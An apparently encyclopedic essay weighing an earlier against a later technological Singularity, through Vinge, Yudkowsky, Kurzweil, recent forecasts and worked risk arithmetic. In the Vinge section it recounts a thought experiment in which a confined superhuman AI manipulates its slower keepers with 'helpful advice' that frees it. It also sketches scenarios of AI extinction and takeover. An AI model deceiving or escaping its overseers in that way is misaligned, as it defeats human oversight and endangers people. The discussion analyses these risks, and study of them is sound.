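# Is an earlier technological Singularity better for humans than a later one?

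## What it means for the Singularity to come earlier or later

The technological Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence that then drives further progress. After it, the models people use to understand human affairs stop applying. People have disagreed since the 1990s about whether humans would fare better if it came soon or late.

The reasoning behind the idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control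 it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

The word "singularity" goes back to John von Neumann, who used it in conversation in the 1950s for the acceleration of technology in general. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge narrowed its meaning in *Technological Singularity* (1993), making superhuman intellect the essence of the event. He explained the expected speed of change by analogy. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and a mind that ran such trials faster still would open a similar gap. Vinge listed several routes to the Singularity: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected it between 2005 and 2030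 and was uneasy about it being so near.

Most of the later debate is about the route through AI, and it uses two more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters need something easier to check, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets this bar: a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superintelligence is well beyond AGI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". AGI could exist for some years without a Singularity if it did ordinary work well but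 added little to the design of its successors.

The Singularity may not happen on a single day. In 2026 several technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, said that it had already begun, and Altman described it as a continuous curve with no decisive tipping point. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also allows that the launch of superintelligence may be spread out over time, but he treats it as one event because that makes the trade-offs easier to see. References to "the date" below make the same simplification.

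### Date, duration and preparation

"Earlier" and "later" refer to the date of the Singularity. People who argue about the date are often worried instead about how long the transition will last once it starts, or how much work people will have done beforehand to make it safe.

The length of the transition is the time between roughly human-level AI and far superhuman AI. It is hours or days in a hard takeoff and years or decades in a soft one. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) describes a hard takeoff as a rupture in history and a soft one as a gradual process that yields fairly stable machines without runaway cycles of self-improvement. An expert's opinion about the date doesn't determine their opinion about the length. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports polls from 2012 and 2013 that asked researchers about the two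 separately. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of machines being able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and a 75% chance within thirty years. The median for thirty years was 90% among people from the AGI field and 50% among the most-cited AI authors.

Preparation is harder to measure because the amount done in a year varies. McAleese names several factors that affect how much a year of work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue goals that are good for people) achieves. More researchers can work on more problems at once. Researchers solve the easy problems first, so later work may achieve less. But work done close to the Singularity is more likely to concern the kind of system that will matter.

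People also disagree about what counts as preparation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the sceptical view that only alignment is worth preparing, because the other problems can wait until people have an aligned superintelligence to help solve them. Anyone who accepts this view will see little value in a decade spent on, say, new laws and institutions.

People could be less prepared for a later Singularity than for an earlier one. In one hypothetical case, the Singularity arrives in 2030, after many people have spent ten years working seriously on making it safe. In another, it arrives in 2050 and nobody has done any such work. McAleese's rough estimates can be used to compare the risks. McAleese supposed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss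 of humanity's potential, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. If the risk in both cases starts at 50% in 2020, it falls to 40% by 2030 in the first case and is still 50% in 2050 in the second. If people in the second case had worked on safety for all thirty years, the risk would have fallen to 20%. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values.

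A later Singularity gives people more time to prepare. Someone who wants to delay it for safety has to assume that people will use that time. Someone who wants it sooner has to assume that they wouldn't, that their preparations would achieve little, or that the harm from waiting would outweigh the benefits of preparing.

Whether the Singularity comes earlier or later, the transition can be short or long. In a slow, or "soft", takeoff, people can watch early systems go wrong and keep preparing during the change, while in a fast, or "hard", one they have to rely on the preparations they have already made. Bostrom makes a related distinction between the time until AGI becomes available and any pause between then and its full use. Bostrom argues that researchers would learn faster during the pause because they would have the real system to study, so a month of waiting at that stage could be worth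 more than a month now.

### Better for whom

People commonly use two standards to judge whether an outcome is better for humans. On the person-affecting view, the interests of people who exist now count, and it is not a loss if someone who might have existed is never born. On the impersonal view, all possible future lives count as much as present ones.

The choice matters because delay and catastrophe harm different people. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If a successful Singularity brought cures for disease and ageing, each year of delay would deprive many of those people of a much longer life. That is a very large loss on the person-affecting view but a small one on the impersonal view, because humanity might last for millions of years. A few decades of delay would take away a tiny fraction of that future, whereas extinction would take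 away all of it.

The person-affecting view and the impersonal view can each favour speed or delay, depending on the circumstances. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, says that the person-affecting view probably favours faster technology as things stand. The guide adds that people who hold this view should grow more afraid of catastrophe once they have a fair chance of very long lives, because they then have far more to lose. Someone who holds the impersonal view has a reason to hurry if extinction is likely during the wait.

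### Background risk and transition risk

Whether an earlier Singularity is better also depends on how dangerous the wait is compared with the event itself. Background risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the Singularity has not happened, from sources such as ageing, war or engineered disease. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the Singularity itself ends in catastrophe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls these state risks and step risks, while *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the term "transition risk" to the philosopher Toby Ord. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of background risk. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Background risk therefore always gives some reason to end the exposure sooner. Transition risk does not grow merely because time passes,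 so it gives no such general reason for haste or delay.

Suppose that background dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that the Singularity carries a single 10% risk. Over twenty years, the background risk adds up to about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰). Waiting twenty years and then taking the same 10% risk is therefore worse than going ahead at once. Waiting lowers the total risk only if it makes the transition safe enough to bring the 10% risk below about 8.2%. To reach that break-even point in twenty years, the remaining transition risk would have to fall by about 1% each year.

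This sum includes only dangers to humanity as a whole, in line with the impersonal view. On the person-affecting view, the background risk also includes ordinary deaths, and they change the result. Sixty-two million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, about 14% of the people now alive would die within twenty years, and the true share would be higher because they would all be getting older. If the Singularity came at once with its 10% transition risk, 90 in 100 of today's people would live to benefit. If a twenty-year wait removed that risk altogether, at most 86 in 100 would. But if the wait reduced the transition risk from 50% to 10%, about 77 in 100 would live to benefit, compared with 50 in 100 if the Singularity came at once. These figures assume that a successful Singularity would immediately end ordinary deaths, and they leave out the value of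 the years people live in the meantime.

Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, but that risk accumulates. Surgery concentrates a much larger risk in one day and offers many more years of life if it succeeds. The patient may also benefit from waiting if a better surgeon is likely to become available.

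The figure of 0.1% a year is only an illustration, and the actual risk is hard to estimate. McAleese cites Ord's estimate that natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, about a thousandth of the illustrative figure. Nearly all of a background risk as high as 0.1% a year would therefore have to come from human activity, and estimates of that risk are mostly judgement.

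Kenzi Amodei, who disagrees with Bostrom in the guide *Superintelligence 27*, suspected that the known dangers are only part of the total. There are some 10<sup>22</sup> stars within view but no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so some step from a star to such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If humanity has not yet passed that step, something tends to destroy civilisations at about this stage. On this argument, a runaway AI is an unlikely cause because it would also spread visibly through space. One reader of the guide answered that an AI might well destroy its makers and then stay where it was. Humanity may also have already passed the hard step, such as the origin of life, in which case the lack of visible civilisations is no cause for alarm.

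### Forecasts of the date

The question has become pressing because many forecasters now expect the decisive developments within a few years, though others still put them decades away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote on 13 November that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year Patel would have said most of a decade or more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published on 27 November, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Erdil doubts whether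 AIs could keep speeding up AI research for long on a fixed stock of computing power. An expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May gave later dates still. Its median member gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

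These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. The panel also answered before the advances of the summer and autumn, and its members may tend to predict dates that are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had been further off. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem until about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. Underestimating progress in mathematics does not prove that a forecaster is underestimating progress toward AGI, but it is a reason to take the early dates seriously.

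The earliest forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues make this assumption, as does Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, who in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. People could therefore still change the date by choosing to slow down. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every conversation about AI safety in San Francisco is now about whether an intelligence explosion is near and whether to "pace" AI (deliberately slow the growth of its capabilities), though Smith doubts that this is the right conversation.

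## Vernor Vinge's case for a slow approach, 1993 to 2011

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In it, he asked whether people could avoid the Singularity and, if not, whether they could guide it so as to survive. He thought they couldn't avoid it if it was possible at all, but might be able to guide it. In later notes, talks and interviews, he came to think that their chances of guiding it successfully depended on how long the transition took.

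### The argument of 1993

Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for thirty years, so Vinge committed to a window of 2005 to 2030.

Vinge's forecast depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off and the Singularity might never happen. In notes he added in 2003, he said he now thought the strongest reason for doubt was that people might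 build powerful enough hardware but never learn to write software complex enough to use it. He kept his dates anyway, and Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that the Singularity was still on schedule. The window he gave ends in about four years.

Vinge next argues in the essay that nobody can prevent the Singularity. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it. He thought a law against such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first.

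Vinge thought that neither physical confinement nor rules would contain superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use either method, and then examine the machines' output before using it. Vinge asked the reader to imagine living as a prisoner in a house, with little access to information, under masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Two years for the prisoner would be about one minute for the masters.

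Vinge regarded this prisoner as the easy case because it has an ordinary mind running fast, which he called "weak superhumanity". The harder case was "strong superhumanity", a mind that was better as well as faster. A dog's mind could run at high speed for a thousand years without reaching any human insight, and people might be just as unable to reach the insights of a strongly superhuman mind.

Vinge objected to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. This argument applies more widely than the one about the prisoner, which depends on the machine wanting to get out and its keepers acting on advice they don't fully understand. The economic argument applies to any safety measure that reduces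 performance, but not to one that leaves performance unchanged or makes the machine more useful.

Vinge's claims about competition and control are hard to reconcile. If nobody can control a superhuman machine, the country that builds one first gains nothing, and a government that understood this would have little reason to race. But competitors decide on one small advance at a time, and each advance short of a superhuman machine may benefit whoever makes it.

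Vinge wrote that the result could be "pretty bad". Humans might become extinct, and he thought that this might not be the most frightening possibility. He drew an analogy with the ways people treat animals. A world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as parts of devices or of larger minds. Some of these might closely resemble people, but with a devotion to their task that would put a person in a mental hospital today.

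Even the best outcome Vinge could imagine troubled him. Humans might become their own successors and live as long as the universe lasted. But a mind that stayed the same size would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it had been. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil. To judge whether an early Singularity would be better for humans, we therefore have to decide how much a person can change and still be the one who benefits.

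Vinge wrote that, for all his optimism about technology, he would feel more comfortable if the Singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty. But he thought that people, who would start the process, could choose starting conditions that made a good outcome more likely. He compared this to setting off an avalanche, where a small push can have large effects but it may not be clear which push is right.

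### Hard and soft takeoff

In his 2003 notes, Vinge tied the value of planning to the speed of the transition. In a hard takeoff, he wrote, the transition to superhuman control takes "just a few hundred hours" and would be very hard to plan for. A soft takeoff takes "decades, perhaps more than a century", which leaves time for planning and careful experiment.

Two years later, he was using shorter periods for both hard and soft takeoffs. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) put a hard takeoff at a few days or hours and a soft one at some years. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a hard takeoff as one that might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. A soft takeoff would again take years, and people might disagree about when it had begun and ended.

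The change in the definition of a soft takeoff from decades to years matters for the argument because a five-year transition, much too short to count as soft in 2003, did count in 2005. Five years is long enough for people to notice what is happening and respond, but much less clearly long enough for them to try out new laws and institutions and correct the mistakes. Vinge's wording also became more cautious. In April 2005 he said only that there "might be time to plan" and to build good relations with the new minds.

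Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be hopeful about a hard one, which he called "a Very Bad Thing". He thought a hard takeoff would be more like a natural disaster than a social change. He suggested that it might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as an accidental marketing success, or at the climax of a military arms race.

Vinge's worst case was an arms race. Two countries each run a secret programme to build a superhuman mind, and each believes that whoever finishes first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology. In the last few hours they go through the equivalent of decades of spying, take enormous chances and hand over all human judgement to machines with destructive aims. In 1998 he had written that this "might be a real extinction event". His account was a story, and formal models of such races came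 later.

Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, but he thought a hard one was a serious possibility and often the more likely one. He explained why in a 2008 essay for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. He imagined researchers trying variations on a general theory until one experiment worked and transformed the world within hours. He also pointed to the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and to the rise of humans, who could change things far faster than other animals.

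Neither comparison supports a takeoff within hours very well. Slammer copied itself quickly onto existing machines but didn't become more intelligent. Early humans outpaced other animals but still took many thousands of years to transform the world. The human comparison does suggest that a more capable kind of mind can work on a much shorter timescale than its predecessors, but we can't tell from it how short.

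Some of Vinge's contemporaries doubted that the transition would be so fast. The economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from 13 people, along with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). The philosopher Max More thought that people would probably build human-level AI but that superintelligence might take much longer. He expected its effects to spread gradually, because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Hanson argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so a more intelligent designer would face a harder design problem and progress would not necessarily keep accelerating.

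Vinge told More that he still expected a very fast transition. A slow one, he added, would be "ever so much safer, and I hope for one". If More and Hanson were right, people would have time to adjust during the transition whenever it came, so an early Singularity would be much less alarming. Their objection persists in 2026 in a newer form, Erdil's doubt that AIs could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of computing power.

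Nick Bostrom, who also took part, argued that if people could predict nothing beyond the Singularity, as Vinge had suggested, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not tell what their actions would lead to. Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding, but he conceded that a milder view had come to seem more plausible to him. He also said that speculating about such minds would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff.

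Vinge later gave a clearer answer. In Ottinger's *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011), he said that the consequences of the Singularity were essentially unknowable but that the run-up to it was not. People could see that some routes led to a very quick transition, and that those routes were probably dangerous. On this view, people can prepare for the Singularity by choosing which route to take.

### Intelligence amplification

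Vinge favoured intelligence amplification, which means using machines to raise human intellect. In 1993 he thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing human intelligence. It was also already happening whenever people got better at finding information or passing it on. His suggestions included chess tournaments for human-computer teams, decision software that took guidance from its user as well as giving it, and networks that helped a group think better than its members could alone.

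By September 2005 Vinge was recommending amplification as a way to try for a soft takeoff. He thought there were very good arguments against trying to ban research, and amplification needed no ban. Thousands of researchers were working on it, many without ever thinking about the Singularity, and it could help them keep up as the runaway approached. He admitted that it might not slow the transition, but it could let people think about events and keep some control over them. The internet could bring in very large numbers of other people to watch and advise.

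So Vinge's main proposal for safety was for people to become more capable at the same time as their machines, not to wait. If amplification is the easier route, putting more work into it could even make the Singularity happen sooner.

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that humans evolved through millions of years of violence and still carry that "bloody baggage" in their brains, where it may now be suicidal. He argued that machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive. If humans were going to turn themselves into gods, Gannis said, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted everything except this last point. In his essay, he similarly worries that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

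To reduce the danger, Vinge suggested strongly encouraging public research on amplification, since nobody could ban secret military research on it. He also suggested sharing the benefits with as many people as possible, since humanity as a whole is already wiser than any one person. In 2010 he added that an abrupt and extreme form of amplification would not be especially safe, but that amplification could also come gradually. He was more relaxed in Richard Marshall's interview *time will tell*, where he said that humans had a lot of potential for moral improvement. The interview is undated but followed Vinge's 2011 novel *The Children of the Sky*.

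These replies address the danger that a few people will get far ahead of everyone else, but they do less about the baggage itself. If greater intelligence makes violent people more dangerous, giving it to everybody produces many dangerous people instead of a few. Vinge described a similar worry in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview, where he imagined technology that would let anyone "having a bad hair day" devastate a continent. Gannis's alternative is also incomplete, because a machine designed from scratch could be either less or more destructive than a human.

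Amplification may also help people keep up only for a while. Vinge told Marshall that minds could probably run on materials that would let them be much faster and larger than biological minds. In 2010 he claimed only that humans and their first enhancements were in a position to keep up with early events and "perhaps even influence them". That could still be valuable if early events determine what follows.

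### A world without a Singularity

Vinge never treated the absence of a Singularity as safe. He told both of his 2005 audiences that a Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future, and he repeated this in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). This endorsement is weaker than it may seem. Suppose that of 100 possible futures, 60 are catastrophes, 30 contain a Singularity that goes well, and 10 are acceptable futures without one. A Singularity is then the most likely non-catastrophic future, even if it also causes most of the catastrophes. Vinge said in September 2005 that the Singularity could itself be catastrophic, but he gave no probability.

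In the 2007 talk, Vinge imagined that programmers never learn to make full use of their hardware. Big software projects fail, demand for better computers disappears, and people come to call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". Some of this might be comforting, since people would have time to catch up with what they already knew. But the threats from war, environmental damage and resource shortages would remain.

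Vinge was most afraid of a return to "mutual assured destruction", the strategy in which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening annihilation. Between 1970 and 1990, he said, countries might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days, perhaps without a political decision to do so. He thought a return to that situation was very plausible and, combined with environmental stress, could destroy civilisation. He expected terrorism to become a threat to human existence later, as destructive technology spread.

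Vinge also sketched two futures in which humans survive the century. In one, the population declines peacefully and everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living. In the other, which he found much more plausible, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He warned that the worst collapses could probably kill everyone on Earth.

In Hanson's collection, the science-fiction writer David Brin had made the related point that weapons of mass destruction were becoming available to more and more people, so humanity needed to grow wiser quickly to survive. Vinge agreed that self-destruction was quite plausible. He thought it explained better than the Singularity why humans see no sign of other civilisations.

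These fears give some support to an earlier Singularity, but less than they would if the alternative were never having one. A ten-year delay adds ten years of exposure to nuclear war but doesn't condemn people to thousands of years of collapse and recovery. People can also reduce the dangers in other ways. In his talk, Vinge recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as the best hope for long-term survival. He also recommended research into longer healthy lives, partly because people who expect to be alive in 500 years will find it natural to plan that far ahead.

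### What the case for waiting must assume

Most of what Vinge feared comes from abrupt transitions, and an early Singularity doesn't have to be abrupt. If people and computer networks had begun a thirty-year merger into a superhuman system in 2005, the Singularity would have been early but soft. By Vinge's standard, that would be safer than a late, hard Singularity in which a laboratory experiment transforms the world in one afternoon in 2060.

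Vinge returned to his wish for a thousand years' distance in the 2007 interview, where he told Reason that if the Singularity were 1,000 years away, many people would see it as the happy result of centuries of human effort. He was scared that it might happen within twenty years. Distance gives people longer to prepare and puts the event outside their own lifetimes, but only the preparation makes it safer. If the Singularity had been postponed for a thousand years, people alive in 1993 would have escaped the danger but missed any cure for ageing. The people of 2993 would then have faced the same event, with whatever preparations their ancestors had left them.

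An earlier Singularity is therefore worse only if it arrives more abruptly or people are less prepared for it. This can happen in an arms race, where haste brings the date forward and makes the rivals careless. But the race causes both the early date and the danger, so a delay that left the race going would only give the rival governments better machines to race with.

A delay helps only if people use it to prepare, for example through Vinge's amplification projects. But Vinge expected that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that most planning would fail in a hard takeoff. The preparations would therefore have to work without warning.

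The case for a slow approach also assumes that waiting doesn't add more danger than it removes. Vinge's fears about nuclear war and terrorism count against this assumption, though how strongly depends on probabilities he didn't give. Waiting might also make the transition more abrupt, if hardware keeps improving while software lags behind.

Vinge rejected the last assumption, that somebody can enforce the delay. He told Marshall that no tyranny could stop the Singularity if the technology was possible, and that only something like a nuclear war could stop or slow progress towards it. His argument about incentives is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay. Rivals who would never give up a powerful machine might still agree to build it five years later if each could check that the others were waiting too. Without such checks, the most careful developers would stop and the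 others would carry on, perhaps in secret military programmes. That would bring the world closer to the arms race that Vinge feared most, so a failed delay could be worse than no delay.

Since he didn't believe in delay, Vinge concentrated on making the transition gentle. He told Marshall that the Singularity would probably be very good for humanity, and that the main aim should be to avoid disasters such as nuclear war and to make progress as safe as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the commentators in 1998, believed the Singularity was both good and inevitable. Vinge replied that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!", but that many of the most successful ideologies had relied on the same combination of beliefs, whether or not their claims were true.

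## The case for arriving as soon as possible, and what it assumes

Yudkowsky was one of the most insistent early advocates of a quick Singularity. He came across the idea in 1996, and within months he had written an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity". At 17, he announced it to a mailing list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), along with an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He followed this advice until at least 2001, although his reasons for it changed.

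### Yudkowsky's reasons for haste, 1996 to 2001

The essay opens with a calculation, which appears in the blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AIs as fast as humans do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), after which the speed would in theory be infinite. Yudkowsky's figures put the Singularity in 2021, and he added that he would like to bring it about sooner.

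The calculation assumes that progress depends only on how fast the designers think. If each generation of chips also takes at least six months to build, the intervals stop shrinking at six months. Speed would still grow very quickly but would never become infinite.

The simplest reason Yudkowsky (2000) gave for haste in *The Singularitarian Principles* was that 150,000 people were dying every day. He said that most of the survivors lived in quiet desperation. He hoped that a superintelligence would permanently end death, pain, poverty and tyranny and let every human being keep growing for ever. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see it. He argued that delay would leave humanity with the same basic options and condemn many living people to die of old age.

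Yudkowsky was also confident that a superintelligence would be good. In the memoir *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that it seemed obvious to him that intelligence was closely tied to morality, because he had worked out his own ethics by reasoning, and a chimpanzee cannot understand the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about when two people should cooperate. He concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality". People would then not need to work out what an AI should value, because it would discover the right values itself.

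By 1998 Yudkowsky was less sure that the Singularity would be good for humans. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) still expected superintelligent beings to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for their atoms anyway if efficiency required it. He still wanted to go ahead, because every earlier generation had died and some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so he saw no reason to put it off. The following year, in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) described humanity's role in the cosmos as becoming or creating its successors. Someone who accepts that view can want an early Singularity without believing that it would be better for humans.

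His other reason was that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that could build almost anything, including weapons, molecule by molecule. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by about 2010, and expected AI around 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, around 2040. He thought a war fought with nanotechnology would probably follow soon after its invention and could kill everyone, so he argued that people had to speed up AI by ten years or more. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself repeatedly, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. At first he wanted an open-source industry to help.

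He didn't think people were in a position to be "picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. den Otter (1999) disagreed in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a mailing-list reply to a message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. den Otter thought that Yudkowsky overestimated the danger from nanotechnology and underestimated the danger from superintelligence, which he compared to a god facing "monkeys with fancy toys". He preferred no Singularity to one that left him at the mercy of such a being, even a moral one, because he didn't intend to die just because an objective morality required it. He recommended moving to Mars and delaying the Singularity, almost whatever the consequences, until he could become superhuman himself.

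den Otter's alternative was hardly a plan for humanity, since it would save only the few people who got away. But he had found a real gap in Yudkowsky's argument. If the chance of surviving a war was low, that was a reason to avoid the war. It was not evidence that people would survive the AI.

### Ray Kurzweil's version

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicts the Singularity for about 2045. He argues that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on the University of Southern California's website, includes one of his best-known claims, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. Poverty, disease and want would disappear.

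The figure of 20,000 follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade and we count each whole decade at its final rate. Ten decades then contain 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the rate in 2000. Half of this comes in the last decade, and someone who died in 2050 would have seen only 3% of it. Someone who believes this would expect to gain a lot from living a little longer or from getting the same progress a little sooner.

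Kurzweil predicts the Singularity more than he campaigns to hasten it. He bases his date for it on a trend, so in practice he mostly advises people not to obstruct that trend. He rejects broad bans on technology because he thinks they would need totalitarian enforcement, deprive people of the benefits and drive research underground. But he accepts narrow bans, for example on self-replicating machines that could survive in the wild, and he wants more work on defences against dangerous technology. He also expects people to merge with their machines gradually, much as Vinge hoped. The Singularity he looks forward to is therefore gentler than the one Yudkowsky was planning in 1999, in which a program would redesign itself until it was far beyond human control.

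### The premises of the argument

Neither of them set the case out step by step. As an argument that an earlier Singularity is better for people alive today, it needs five premises:

1. The expected outcome is good for people alive now.
2. The chance of a good outcome does not improve with preparation.
3. Waiting has large costs that nothing else would remove.
4. The benefits reach most people soon enough to save them.
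5. Hurrying changes only the date, and not who builds the superintelligence or how abruptly it arrives.

The expected outcome would be bad if a superintelligence were likely to kill people or leave them worse off. It could be bad even if Yudkowsky was right about supermorality, because morality would protect people only if the superintelligence knew what was right and acted on it, and if what was right included keeping humans alive. His comparison with chimpanzees supports only the claim about knowledge. Knowing what is right doesn't guarantee acting on it, just as a person can understand the prisoner's dilemma perfectly well and still cheat.

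The argument can hold even if a good outcome isn't certain. Suppose that a good Singularity gives each person another 1,000 years of life, a bad one kills everyone at once, and the odds never change. If people wait twenty years, about 86% of them survive to face the Singularity, on the death rate used earlier, and the average person gets about 18.6 years of life in the meantime. With *p* as the chance of a good outcome, hurrying gives more expected years of life if 1,000*p* is greater than 18.6 + 860*p*, which is true when *p* is above about 13%. If a good Singularity gives only 200 extra years, *p* has to be above about 66%. So a person who expects a very long life afterwards could rationally accept a large risk, as long as waiting wouldn't reduce it.

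That condition, the premise about preparation, is the weakest of the five. It is false if people can do anything beforehand to make a good outcome more likely, such as learning how to give an AI the right goals or how to test whether it has them. Such work could improve the odds even if Yudkowsky is right that delay wouldn't change humanity's basic options, so his claim doesn't establish the premise.

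A weaker version of the premise would allow preparation to help a little. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay breaks even, in the number of people who live to benefit, if it raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.75% of its current value. A 50% chance would have to rise to only about 50.4%. McAleese's guess that a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk would be more than enough. A 95% chance would have to rise by about 0.7 points, which is harder when so little risk remains. These figures leave out ageing and the years people live while they wait. Even so, they show that the argument for speed can fail when preparation achieves quite modest results, and that it fails most easily when the Singularity is very dangerous.

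In 1999 Yudkowsky described a formal way of choosing between plans, which is to multiply the probability of each future by its value. He never did the arithmetic himself, but he used rules of thumb derived from it. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while for another action the chances are 20% and 45%. He counted the Singularity as a single outcome, which left out the possibility that it could be good or bad. Suppose the second action is slower and allows more preparation, so that it has a 40% chance of a good Singularity and a 5% chance of a bad one, while the faster action has a 25% chance of each. The slower action is then better, because it makes war less likely and a good Singularity more likely, even though it lowers the overall chance of a Singularity.

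Yudkowsky predicted two harms from waiting, and only one has happened. He told the mailing list to expect a war before 2015, but it has not taken place, and nobody has built the weapons. If people had rushed out a badly designed seed AI by 2010 to avoid that war, they would have taken an enormous risk to escape a danger at least eleven years further off than he had predicted. Ordinary deaths did continue as he said they would. At 150,000 a day, nearly 900 million people died between 2010 and 2026.

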